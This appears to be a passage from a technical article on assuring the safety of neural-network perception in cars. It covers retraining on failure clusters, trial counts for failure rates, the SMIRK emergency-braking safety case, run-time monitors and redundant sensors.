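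A fresh test set would settle much of this. The simulators supply correct labels, so the researchers could generate new images of eyes, and new head poses using a face that appeared in neither the training nor the test images. They would then test the original network, one retrained on random images and one retrained on images chosen by cluster. If choosing images by cluster still gave better results, the improvement would be general; otherwise, the method had mostly fitted the old test set. These simulated images would still not show how the networks perform on real drivers.

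### Checking that retraining removed a cause

The overall score cannot show that retraining fixed a particular cluster. Rerunning the retrained network on the images in that cluster gives a comparison biased in its favour. The cluster contains only images the old network got wrong, so the old network scores zero on it, and any change to the weights is likely to correct a few. A network that had only swapped old errors for new ones would therefore appear to have improved.

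A fair test needs new images that share the suspected cause, including some that the old network would have handled correctly. For the cluster of heads turned fully to the right, engineers could generate several hundred such images and run both the old and retrained networks on them.

"Removed" is also too strong for the published results. After retraining with SAFE, the gaze detector still had about four fifths as many failures as before. A carmaker could claim at most that retraining had reduced some causes of failure, and would have to decide whether the remaining failures were acceptable.

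Retraining may also fail outright. Koopman cites a March 2026 WIRED report about a school district that tried without success to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses. He suspects that end-to-end networks make bad behaviour harder to correct because engineers cannot easily tell which training data would change it, but he calls this speculation.

### How many trials a failure rate needs

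If a network fails with probability *p* on each trial and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a perfect result, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

After *n* trials without a failure, engineers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/*n*. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. To show that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, they need about 30,000 trials with no failures. They need about 47,400 trials in total if one failure occurs, and about 63,000 if two occur.

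Even a good network can easily fail this test. If its true failure rate is 1 in 20,000, half the permitted rate, it has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 trials without a failure. If the rate is 1 in 100,000, the chance is 74%.

For whole vehicles, the required test distance becomes impractical. Koopman suggests testing for 3 to 10 times the distance expected between serious accidents. If one serious accident is expected every 100 million miles, the shortest adequate test is 300 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take nearly 14 years to cover that distance.

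Most random tests also cover easy situations. DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* gives the example of one car following another. At most combinations of speed and distance, nothing dramatic happens, so random testing may produce too few failures to estimate their rate. Testers can instead test difficult conditions more often and then correct the estimate for how rare those conditions are.

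Clusters can help by suggesting which conditions to test. Suppose a driver's head is fully turned in 1 of every 1,000 moments when a warning might be needed. If engineers test 3,000 of these turned-head moments and find no failures, the failure rate for turned heads is below 1 in 1,000, so turned heads contribute less than one failure per million moments overall. A random test would need about 3 million trials to include as many turned heads. But engineers have to know how often the condition occurs on the road, and they must add the risk from every other condition, including those nobody has listed.

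They also have to decide what counts as a trial. The gaze detector's error rate after retraining with SAFE is 3.26% per image, about 326 times the 1 in 10,000 target, so it would fail any such test on single images. A more useful trial is one occasion when a driver looks away from the road for too long, where a failure means the driver gets no warning.

A statistical limit does not determine what rate is tolerable. Koopman, in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, argues that reducing total harm is only a starting point. One reason to agree is that average risk can fall even as risk rises for one group, such as people working on the road.

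### Why video frames are not independent trials

At 20 frames per second, 30,000 frames make 25 minutes of video. A perfect score on 25 minutes of one driver's face doesn't show that the detector works for 9,999 out of 10,000 drivers. If the network handles one frame correctly, it will probably handle the next one too, because the two are nearly identical.

Statisticians have a rough correction for this:

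effective number of trials = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)

Here *n* is the total number of frames, *m* is the number in each drive, and *r* measures how strongly errors within a drive are correlated, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (the frames in a drive all fail or all pass). With 50 drives of 600 frames each and an *r* of 0.5, the 30,000 frames provide about as much evidence as 100 independent trials. A perfect score would then show only that the failure rate was below about 3%, rather than the 0.01% that 30,000 independent frames would support.

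Counting whole drives helps, but separate drives can still share a driver, a camera or a week of good weather. The number of independent trials depends on what causes the failures. If faces are the main cause, engineers should count the number of different people filmed, regardless of how many hours they film each person.

### What earlier tests are worth after retraining

On a strict view, a retrained network is a new product, so its safety record starts again at zero. One contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on an engineering mailing list, makes a comparison with aircraft. Accident records show that most large airliners have been safe, but the regulator has to decide whether a new type will be safe before it has a record.

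Engineers can still use some of the old evidence, because the new network can fail only where the old one failed or where a negative flip occurred:

new failure rate ≤ old failure rate + negative flip rate

If earlier tests showed that the old network's failure rate was below 1 in 10,000, and new tests show the same for negative flips, the new network's rate is below 2 in 10,000. (The confidence in the combined figure is a little lower, at least 90% if each part has 95%.)

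Finding negative flips also takes less labelling than finding failures. A negative flip always changes the network's output, so engineers can run the old and new networks on a large pool of unlabelled images and label only those where the outputs differ. If the outputs differ on 50 images out of a million, people have to label only those 50. This works only if the pool resembles the conditions on the road, and it misses failures that the two networks share.

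### The SMIRK safety case

SMIRK is an emergency braking system for pedestrians that a Swedish research project built in a simulator and published with its complete safety case. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, stress that nobody should use it in a real vehicle. A radar detects an object ahead, and if a collision is less than four seconds away, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian.

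The project followed AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York. The six stages of AMLAS cover the scope of the argument, the safety requirements, the data, the training, the verification of the network and its integration into the vehicle. Together they produce 34 documents, datasets and other pieces of evidence. Borg and colleagues had to address most of the same premises, although they did not use clustering or retrain a finished network.

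SMIRK's developers made it easier to find every kind of failure by severely limiting the operational design domain. SMIRK works only on rural roads in clear daylight, at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. The developers also formally inspected the requirements and data specifications, and used capture-recapture on the reviewers' findings to estimate how much work remained. That estimate covered problems in the requirements document, not failures of the network.

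For the tests of the whole system, they listed six properties of a scene, such as the pedestrian's appearance and walking direction, which gave 2,430 combinations. They reduced these to 25 scenarios that they say cover every pair of values, but 25 is too few, because six appearances and five directions alone make 30 pairs and each scenario can cover only one of them. Only one of the 25 has a person heading straight for the car, running from 20 metres away. SMIRK braked at the first opportunity but barely slowed down before the collision.

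On the reuse of test data, SMIRK's safety case is much stronger than the HUDD and SAFE experiments. The developers trained the network on three simulated people, tested it internally on two others and kept three more for the final verification. Engineers from a company that had not helped develop the network led that verification.

The final test used 208,884 images from only 1,888 scripted runs, or about 110 images per run. A pedestrian appeared in 1,848 of the runs. If the network had passed all of those, the 3/*n* rule would give an upper limit of 0.16% on the failure rate. Treating each pedestrian image as independent would lower that limit to 0.0015%. Both limits are too optimistic if failures depend on what a person looks like, because the test included only three people. With three independent trials and no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as 63%.

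Borg and colleagues took SMIRK's required accuracy of 93% from an example in the AMLAS guidance and checked whether it was feasible. None of SMIRK's pass marks come from a calculation of tolerable harm. Under another requirement, in 99% of five-image sequences, the network may miss a pedestrian at most once. The reported results use a looser limit of 97%. The complete system achieved 97.7%, which meets the looser limit but not the 99% requirement.

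### Safety cases since SMIRK

*Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) builds on a safety case for an object-detection network in a self-parking car. It puts the argument in a formal language so that software can calculate how much confidence each claim deserves, using evidence about the network and the car's current operating conditions. This would let the argument that the failure rate is tolerable change with those conditions, for example when it gets dark. But the software can only assess claims and hazards that someone has written down, so it offers little protection against unknown kinds of failure.

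*Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) develops reusable arguments for vision-language-action models, using the driving system SimLingo. It lists SMIRK alongside safety cases for a network that predicts the paths of other road users and for vehicles trained by trial and error.

Such safety cases take a lot of work to maintain when the network is retrained often. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* notes that few tools exist to automate AMLAS tasks such as managing evidence and generating the safety case. After each retraining, engineers would have to check, largely by hand, which of the 34 pieces of evidence still applied.

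### Run-time monitors

When a premise is weak, engineers can add protection that does not depend on it, such as a run-time monitor that checks the network while the car is driving and intervenes when something looks wrong.

Koopman describes a design with a "doer" and a "checker". The doer can be a neural network that nobody fully trusts. The checker is simpler, conventional software, developed to a higher safety standard, that triggers a safe response if the doer leaves a defined safe region. The design works well for limits that ordinary code can enforce, such as a speed limit. It is much harder to apply to perception, where Koopman's slides show only question marks, because a simple program cannot tell whether the network has missed a pedestrian.

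SMIRK's monitor instead checks for unfamiliar images. The developers trained an autoencoder on the same images as the pedestrian detector, so it should rebuild familiar objects well and unfamiliar ones badly. If the rebuilt image differs too much from the original, SMIRK rejects the detection and does not brake.

The monitor reduced the number of false detections within 80 metres from 330 to 23, as its designers intended. But within 50 metres, it also raised the share of images with a missed pedestrian from 0.18% to 3.2%. Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK still met its limit of 7%. Their results for each of the three people, at all distances, show where the additional misses came from.

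| Person in the final test | Images | Missed without the monitor | Missed with the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman in business clothes | 67,569 | 74 (0.1%) | 87 (0.1%) |
| Male construction worker | 67,609 | 54 (0.1%) | 2,600 (3.8%) |
| Child | 67,534 | 4,126 (6.1%) | 4,329 (6.4%) |

The construction worker accounts for 92% of the additional misses. Nearly all of them occurred within 50 metres. If the two adults appeared within that distance equally often, SMIRK missed him in roughly 9% of images there. That exceeds the 7% limit, although the limit applies only to all pedestrians together. The published analysis examines the child more closely, but the network mostly missed the child beyond 80 metres, outside the required range.

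The monitor probably treated the construction worker as an unfamiliar object because none of the three people in the training images wore work clothes. Koopman describes a similar failure in an early perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing. In SMIRK, all four whole-system scenarios with the construction worker ended without a collision, but four runs are too few to rule out a problem that affects one image in eleven.

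A monitor's effect on safety therefore depends on what the car does after the monitor rejects an image. In SMIRK, a rejection prevents braking, which keeps the car from stopping for a traffic cone but does not keep it from hitting a person. In a driver-monitoring system, the car could treat a rejected image as a sign of distraction, and a wrong rejection would usually cause only an unnecessary warning.

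Monitors are also unreliable in some situations. SMIRK's was so unreliable at close range that the developers switched it off for objects less than 10 metres away. Some monitors rely on the network's own confidence, but Koopman warns that networks tend to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations. Remote assistance for driverless taxis has the same weakness, because the car requests help only if it detects that it can't handle the situation.

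### Redundant sensors

A second sensor can greatly reduce the number of tests the network needs. Suppose the car may miss at most 1 pedestrian in 10,000. If a radar detects 99 of every 100 pedestrians that the camera misses, the camera network may miss 1 in 100. Engineers can support each of those two figures with about 300 independent trials without a failure, whereas the network alone would need 30,000.

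The radar must be tested on pedestrians that the camera missed, because both sensors might fail in the same situation. A child half hidden by a parked car, for example, may be difficult for both to detect. The failures that HUDD and SAFE collect could provide suitable cases, as long as the car recorded the radar signal at the same time as the image. The simulated eyes and heads in the published experiments have no radar recording.

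How the car combines its sensors affects both missed pedestrians and unnecessary braking. If either sensor alone can trigger braking, the car misses a pedestrian only when both sensors do, but it also brakes for either sensor's false detections. SMIRK brakes only when the radar and the camera network both register a detection and the monitor does not reject it. This reduces unnecessary braking, but the car won't brake if either sensor misses the pedestrian. If the radar misses 1% of pedestrians and the network independently misses 4%, a system like SMIRK misses about 5%, whereas one that brakes on either signal misses 0.04%.
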